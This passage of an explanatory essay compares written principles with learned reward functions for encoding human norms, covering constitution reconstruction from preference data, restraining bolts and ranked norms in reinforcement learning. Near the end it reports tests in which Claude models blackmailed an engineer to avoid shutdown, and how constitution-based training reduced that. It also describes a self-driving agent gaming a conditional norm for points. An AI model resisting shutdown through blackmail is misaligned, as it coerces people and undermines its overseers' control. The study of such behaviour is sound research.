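The researchers chose 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models. They also tried refining Findeis and colleagues' method by dropping weak principles early and having a language model rewrite mediocre ones after looking at cases where they succeeded and failed. The average reconstruction accuracies below are for comparisons not used to find the principles.

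| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority for the most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Combination of many decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |

With the original principles, the language model and majority vote made the same decision in 73% of comparisons. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed in 53% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the principles do influence the decisions. But in 27% of comparisons, the decision depended on which of the two applied the principles.

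When the principles are vague or don't cover a case, the language model can use its own preferences, which often resemble the labellers'. Clifford and colleagues point out that some of its accuracy then comes from the model itself rather than the written explanation. Its higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it interpreted the constitution better. Findeis and colleagues exposed the same problem by swapping the labels.

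A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the principle about warnings favours A, and gives each case the answer at the end of its branch. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles, when $d$ is odd and every principle takes a side. For 29 principles that is 16,384. A tree for a strict priority rule needs only $2d + 1$, or 59. A small tree will therefore tend to make the labellers appear to follow priorities, even if they were weighing many considerations at once and the data don't support a priority rule.

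### Narrow principles and unstable readings

High accuracy can be misleading when a principle applies to very few comparisons. In one constitution for AlpacaEval, the principles had a median accuracy of 100% on the comparisons used to find them, but their median coverage was only 0.4%, or about two comparisons out of 520. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. On new comparisons, the median accuracy fell to about 60%. A broad principle such as "Select the response that is scientifically accurate" applies to many comparisons, but it leaves the annotator model to work out which response is accurate.

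Different discoverers can also produce quite different constitutions from the same data. For PRISM, DeepSeek's principles included showing that one understands the user's concern and considering relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. With a language model as the executor, the two constitutions had reconstruction accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%. They would give readers different pictures of the PRISM participants, and their accuracies are too similar to justify choosing one over the other.

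Even when the wording is fixed, annotator models read it differently. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models.

| | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which answer it favours, when both say it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| One model asked again, original principles | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Two different models, refined principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |

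Two models disagreed about which answer a principle favoured in 27.8% of cases, but a single model disagreed with itself in 19.5%. Only about 8 points of the disagreement can therefore come from stable differences in how the models interpret the words. The rest would remain if everyone used the same model, and it weakens the principles as explanations, because the same model can apply a principle twice and reach different verdicts.

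Refinement helped with some of these problems. It raised agreement between the language model and majority vote from 73% to 78%. It also made majority vote almost as accurate as the language model, which is useful because anyone can check a majority vote by counting. The language model's own accuracy improved by only one point, which is within the margin of error, and different annotator models agreed only slightly more than before.

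The refined principles are also harder to apply. One of them favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Exceptions like this resolve some conflicts that the original list didn't, but they give annotator models more to interpret. Agreement on whether a principle applies fell slightly, largely because of the weakest model.

### Checks for a translation

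Principles translated from learned numbers should pass several checks before anyone relies on them. Which checks matter most depends on whether the principles are meant to describe a dataset, a reward model or a person.

- **New cases.** The principles should predict choices that played no part in finding them, and the same executor should do worse without them. The test also has to be large enough. With 128 comparisons, the number that Clifford and colleagues held out from AlpacaEval, an accuracy of 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.
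- **A second discovery.** Another language model, or another half of the data, should lead to similar principles. If it leads to a different list that predicts equally well, readers need to see both.
- **Stable readings.** Different annotator models, and some people, should apply each principle to the same cases and mostly agree. Asking each of them twice shows how much of the disagreement is noise.
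- **A stated executor.** The rule for combining principles belongs in the text along with any weights. Running a second rule on the same verdicts picks out the cases where the choice of rule matters, such as the answer about medicines, and a person can then decide whether warnings should take priority.
- **Edits.** Adding or removing a feature while keeping the rest of the answer the same should change the decision, and by a meaningful amount. For a reward model this takes seconds. For labellers it means paying people to compare the edited answers.
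- **The person's own view.** Someone whose preferences the principles describe should be able to read and correct them. Researchers should report that person's approval separately from predictive accuracy, and if the two conflict, ask whether the person wants the system to follow past choices or the corrected description.

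## Is it better to state norms explicitly than to leave them as numbers?

Turning learned numbers into written principles takes work and can lose accuracy, so the written principles need to be useful for something. One robot that carries medicines around a hospital might have the written rule "give way to stretchers", while another has a reward function that subtracts 50 for blocking a stretcher. If both always give way, patients won't notice any difference. The difference matters when someone asks why a delivery was late, when the hospital changes its policy, or when a robot meets a situation its designers never considered.

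### The accountability argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others had suggested IRL as a way to give machines human values. Arnold and colleagues reply that this is not enough for machines that work among people. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that applied, and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances.
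2. A machine that works among people therefore has to account for its actions in these terms.
3. A reward function inferred from behaviour doesn't provide such an account.
4. Stated norms provide part of it. People can also dispute them, correct them and teach them in words, and they cover cases that nobody has observed.
5. So the machine should store its norms explicitly and use them to make decisions.

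To illustrate the first premise, they describe someone opening a fire hydrant. She may be putting out a fire or cooling down children in a heat wave, and either could break a restriction on water use during a drought. Her neighbours will want to know why she opened it, and whether she would have done the same on an ordinary day.

The third premise is too strong. With a reward function and a planner, we can change the circumstances and recalculate what the agent would have done. If the features have names, we also get reasons of a sort, such as the pedestrian's negative weight on busy roads. But that weight doesn't show whether she dislikes traffic or thinks it wrong to hold up drivers.

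A total score also hides conflicts. Scheutz and Little point out that a learner without explicit norms has only choices between actions, so it can't explain a choice by saying that one norm takes priority over another. Suppose our robot is late because it waited for a stretcher. With explicit norms, it could report that it had to deliver by noon, that it had to give way, and that giving way takes priority. A nurse who thinks the medicine was more urgent can challenge that priority. With only a reward function, the robot could report that waiting scored 14 and going ahead scored 12, which leaves the nurse with much less to challenge.

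Both norms and reward functions can cover unobserved cases if they use general concepts. Arnold and colleagues note that a machine shouldn't have to try stabbing someone to learn that it is wrong, and a norm makes the experiment unnecessary. A rule against entering patients' rooms also applies in a new wing from the first day, but so does a reward function that subtracts 20 for being in a patient's room. A reward attached to particular places would not carry over, because it lacks the general concept of a patient's room. Norms have a clearer advantage in teaching, because a nurse can state a new rule in one sentence but might need many demonstrations to shift a learned weight.

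Finally, citing a norm explains an action only if the norm played a part in the decision. This is true of a program that plans with logical formulas, because the formulas determine which plans it prefers. But a language model can cite a principle it didn't use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, it is harder to check whether it acted because of the principle it cites.

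### What one score leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers use "reward" for several things, including goals, desires, values and signals that help an agent learn. Suppose the hospital robot's reward function gives 10 for each delivery, subtracts 50 for blocking a stretcher and adds 1 for each corridor closer to the ward. The 10 stands for a goal, the 50 for a norm, and the 1 for a hint that speeds up training. If the hospital reassigns the robot to collecting laundry, the engineers should change the 10 and the 1 but keep the 50. They can't tell this from the numbers alone. Labels would solve the problem for a handwritten reward function, but an ordinary reward model returns only a total.

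Their other objection is that some values are incomparable. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Neither option may be better, and they may not be equally good either. Philosophers often test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the person has no preference between staying and going, and then learns that the job abroad pays \$100 a year more. If the options had been exactly equal, that would settle the matter, because

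$$u(\text{go}) = u(\text{stay}) \;\text{ and }\; u(\text{go} + 100) > u(\text{go}) \;\text{ imply }\; u(\text{go} + 100) > u(\text{stay}).$$

Many people would still be undecided, and no utility function can represent that.

A pair of numbers for each option can represent a person who prefers neither option, even after one improves slightly. If the utility of staying ranges from 4 to 9 and that of going from 5 to 8, and the person prefers an option only when its whole range lies above the other's, they prefer neither. Raising the range for going by 0.1 doesn't change that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest more research on ranges like these and on rewards with a separate number for each value, so they object to a single score and not to numbers in general.

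Writing down the principles "protect political freedom" and "protect people from poverty" doesn't make it any easier for a person to choose between them. But an assistant with both principles can recognise that it has no answer and help the person think the decision through, while one that maximises a score will always recommend an option unless there is an exact tie.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept using a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. They also argue that the labellers whose ratings are used to train chatbots already judge answers against norms. Developers ask them whether an answer follows the instructions or is harmful, not whether they would enjoy it. If that is right, the reward model approximates a standard that someone had in mind, and it makes sense to write that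 standard down.

### Trade-offs and unforeseen cases

When the robot can't both give way to a stretcher and deliver urgent medicines on time, penalties of 50 for blocking a stretcher and 20 for a late delivery settle what it should do. The sentences "give way to stretchers" and "deliver urgent medicines on time" don't. This weakness of sentences is why two ways of applying one constitution so often led to different decisions in the previous section.

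However, the penalties also settle trade-offs that nobody considered. They imply that the robot should block a stretcher to prevent three late deliveries, since three times 20 is more than 50. Probably nobody at the hospital would have approved that. With written rules, the staff can see when a trade-off hasn't been settled, and they can settle it by stating a priority or an exchange rate.

Rules also miss cases their authors didn't foresee. A hospital may forbid running in the corridors, but a nurse should still run to a cardiac arrest. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that the spirit of the norm is what matters in such cases, and that a rigid reading often misses it. They think reinforcement learning misses it too, so they recommend combining common-sense inference with learning from data. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023) describes the same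 tension, in which a responsible agent has to respect norms but also depart from them when following them blindly would make things worse.

Numbers have the same problem with unforeseen cases, as the robot that drove into lava showed, but a rule in words can include its purpose. "Don't run in the corridors, because you might knock a patient over" gives a nurse some idea of when running is worth the risk. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution for its Claude models. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document gives reasons for its values and advice on difficult trade-offs, such as honesty against compassion. This approach makes behavior less predictable, because a robot allowed to break a rule for a good reason may also break it for a bad one. A hospital might therefore sensibly allow no exceptions to a few rules and explain the purpose of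 the rest.

### A description is not a reason

Stating a norm in a clear sentence can also hide how weak the evidence for it is. "Customers must pay before leaving" reads the same whether a program inferred it from ten shoppers or ten thousand. Being explicit helps when the mistake is obvious. Any shop assistant would reject most of the supermarket program's "obligations", but nobody would spot the same mistakes among thousands of weights. It helps less when a false statement sounds plausible, such as a claim that a group prefers concise answers, based on 30 comparisons. Anyone who publishes an inferred norm should therefore publish the evidence with it.

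A correct description of what people do may not be a reason to do it. Arnold and colleagues show this with a simulated shop. An agent can buy a trinket for \$30 that is worth \$60 to it, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100 with probability $p$ of being caught. Buying is worth $60 - 30 = 30$ and stealing is worth $60 - 100p$, so the agent steals whenever $p$ is below 0.3. An IRL program trained on the behavior of such agents will learn to steal too.

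Arnold and colleagues use this example to criticize IRL, but it applies equally to norm inference. A program that searched the same record for a formula could return "never pay". *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) proposes learning norms from text and distinguishing what is normal from what is normative. This should help with shoplifting, since even thieves rarely write that customers ought to steal, but it helps less with prejudice, because people do write prejudiced rules.

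Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of labellers who are mostly insensitive to some forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes. An AI system that learns from their judgements will almost certainly cause harm, however accurately it reproduces them. Turning such judgements into explicit rules can expose the bias, but it can also make it worse. Suppose a letting agency's AI system learns from landlords who avoid tenants with foreign names. The pattern could go unnoticed for years if it were stored as weights spread over names and postcodes, whereas the written rule "prefer tenants with local names" would alarm any lawyer who read it. But if nobody objects, staff may take the rule for official policy and apply it more consistently than the landlords did.

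For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat people's judgements as information about what matters, not as the final standard. They suggest, for example, giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most, or letting copyright holders veto a chatbot that copies their stories even if most users would enjoy it. Such choices can't come from the data, so someone has to defend them with moral or legal arguments.

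### Asking people for principles

Researchers can also ask the public for principles instead of inferring them. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organisations wrote a constitution from the proposals with broad support and trained a model on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this method, Collective Constitutional AI, among those that openly aim at normative principles.

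Asking people directly which norms they endorse avoids the difficulty of inferring whether a choice reflects a norm or a personal preference. Someone who votes for a rule that a chatbot should not give dangerous medical advice is making a judgement about what chatbots should do, but someone who chooses a cautious answer over a bold one may just prefer its tone.

The votes show little about how people would make trade-offs, however. Most people will support both honesty and kindness, which doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell someone whose first novel is bad. Proposals that divide people would reveal more about such cases, but selecting for broad support tends to exclude them. People may also vote for a principle without thinking about what it implies. It would therefore help to ask the same people about particular cases, and to go back to them when their choices conflict with the principles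 they supported. Even then, a majority's prejudices can shape the rules it votes for as easily as they shape its behavior.

### Norms as limits on a reward-seeking agent

Many of these problems are reasons to consider using words and numbers together. Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which an agent considers only the actions that best satisfy its norms, and maximises reward among those. In their example, a small grid has two goals and a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach, so the agent learns to go to the other. The hybrid is stricter than the weighted norms of Kasenberg and Scheutz, which let an agent violate one norm to avoid violating another. In the hybrid, no reward is large enough to justify a violation that the agent could have avoided.

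A restraining bolt enforces norms written as formulas in a version of linear temporal logic by giving the agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies one. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains that this goes wrong with conditional norms. The rule "if pedestrians are at a crossing, nearby cars must stop" counts as satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians. If a self-driving car gets 1 point for every step at which it satisfies the rule and 50 for reaching its destination, it can score more by circling empty streets than by driving there. Normative restraining bolts avoid this by subtracting points for violations, so the car gains nothing from a norm that doesn't apply.

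Designers originally had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate them instead. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions.) Designers only need to rank the norms. The program then finds the policy with the fewest violations of the top norm, breaking ties by the second norm, then the third, and so on. It then calculates the penalties with the smallest total that make this policy the most rewarding. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any agent that maximises its total reward under these penalties will minimise violations in the order of the ranking, where violations count for less the later they occur. The proof doesn't cover an agent that has only partly learned the best policy.

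One test of the method used a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas. One dangerous area lay across the only way to the market. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the dangerous area on the way to the market but avoided another, even though it could have collected more resources by going through it.

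The program set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though reaching the market was the more important norm. As a simplified example, suppose a safer route to the market earns 30 and crosses one dangerous area, a richer route earns 70 and crosses two, and staying at home earns nothing. The safer route beats the richer one only if the penalty for danger is more than 40, say 41. The safer route is then worth 30 − 41 = −11, so a penalty of 12 for missing the market is enough to make the merchant leave home. This penalty can be small because the 30 earned on the safer route already offsets most of the penalty for danger. Anyone who tried to read the ranking from the penalties would get it backwards, which is a good reason to keep the written ranking even after the program has converted it into numbers.

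Stated norms were also easy to change. The merchant estimates future violations separately for each norm, so designers can suspend one without retraining. In one test, the merchant obeyed a ban on taking wood at the first tree. After 15 steps, an exception allowed a merchant with no wood to take some, and it took wood from the second tree. However, calculating the penalties for the two norms about the market and danger took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory, even in a very small simulated world.

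### When a strict ranking goes wrong

A strict ranking can also have absurd results. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, imagine a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. They therefore weaken the ranking by giving each policy the score

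$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average reward}}{\text{maximum reward}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent never violates norm $i$ and 0 if it violates it as often as possible, and $w(i)$ is higher for more important norms.

Suppose one policy has a compliance of 0.99 with the top norm and 0.50 with the second, while another has 0.98 and 0.90, and both earn the same reward. With $b = 10$, the top norm has a weight of 100 and the second a weight of 10. The first policy gets 99 + 5 = 104 points from the norms and the second gets 98 + 9 = 107, so the second wins. If $b$ is above 40, the first wins. A ranking in words doesn't specify how much extra compliance with a minor norm justifies slightly worse compliance with a major one, so the designers have to decide that when they choose $b$.

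Neufeld and colleagues tried this in the video game Pac-Man, with $b = 10$. The more important norm required the agent to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and the other forbade eating any ghosts, so the agent should ideally eat exactly one. They chose the penalties by testing 100 combinations with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and then tried the same penalties with DQN, another standard algorithm.

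| Agent | Games in which it broke the more important norm | Ghosts eaten per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 73% | 3.64 | 1,498 |
| PPO, both norms | 4% | 1.03 | 909 |
| DQN, both norms | 41% | 0.09 | 44 |

PPO learned almost exactly what the designers wanted. DQN had the same norms, ranking and penalties, but it ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten. In about half of its games, it seems to have complied with the more important norm only because its score never reached 100, which is poor play in Pac-Man. Stating a norm precisely lets us measure such failures, but it doesn't prevent them.

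### Do written principles guide language models?

A restraining bolt checks formulas at every step, but a principle such as honesty can't be checked this way. Developers instead use written principles to produce training data. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and write that the document plays a crucial role in training.

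In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using it, mostly on older Claude models. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically after different kinds of additional training.

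| Additional training data | Unethical behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 19% |
| The same kind of advice, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of the right action helped only a little, while adding reasons helped much more. The advice data looked quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This dataset was about a tenth of the size of the one in the second row, and training on it also led to better behaviour on a broader audit than training on cases like the tests did. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

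These results support writing principles down, but they don't isolate the effect of stating a norm. The extra instructions and rewriting that added ethical reasoning may also have improved the answers in other ways. The results also don't show that the trained model uses the constitution as a reference when it acts. Training turns the text into changes in the network's weights, and nobody can look up which principle produced a particular answer.

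OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives less encouraging evidence. It describes training a model on either aligned or misaligned documents. The misaligned documents made the model's behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that improvements from their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Both results may be right, since the two companies used different models, documents and tests. In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

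A good constitution is therefore not enough to show that a model will behave well, but it does give testers something to check the model against. If a constitution forbids deceiving users, a tester can invent situations in which deception would be useful and count how often the model deceives. With only a reward model, a tester can find out whether the language model gets high scores, but not whether high scores go to the right behavior.

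### Choosing between words and numbers

Numbers are enough when the aim is to predict or satisfy preferences among familiar options and mistakes do little harm. A map service can rank routes without a written theory of why drivers avoid a junction. Numbers are also better for recording how strongly people weigh one consideration against another, provided their choices are enough to determine those weights.

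It is better to state norms in words when a decision needs a justification or when people must be able to challenge it. If a hospital passes over a patient for a donor heart, the patient should be able to find out which rule it used and argue that the rule was wrong or misapplied. Words are also better for rules that change often and for prohibitions, since nobody should have to see a machine break a prohibition to find out that it was left out.

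Most practical systems need both explicit norms and numbers. The hospital robot could have a short, ranked list of written rules and a learned reward function for choosing the quickest route the rules allow. If its designers enforce the rules with penalties, they should also publish the rules and their ranking, because readers could infer the wrong order of importance from the penalties alone. For a chatbot, developers can write down what a good answer is and why, use that text to guide labellers and produce training data, and use a reward model for the small trade-offs the text leaves open. They then have to test the finished chatbot in situations unlike its training, because they can't tell from the text or the scores how it will behave there.
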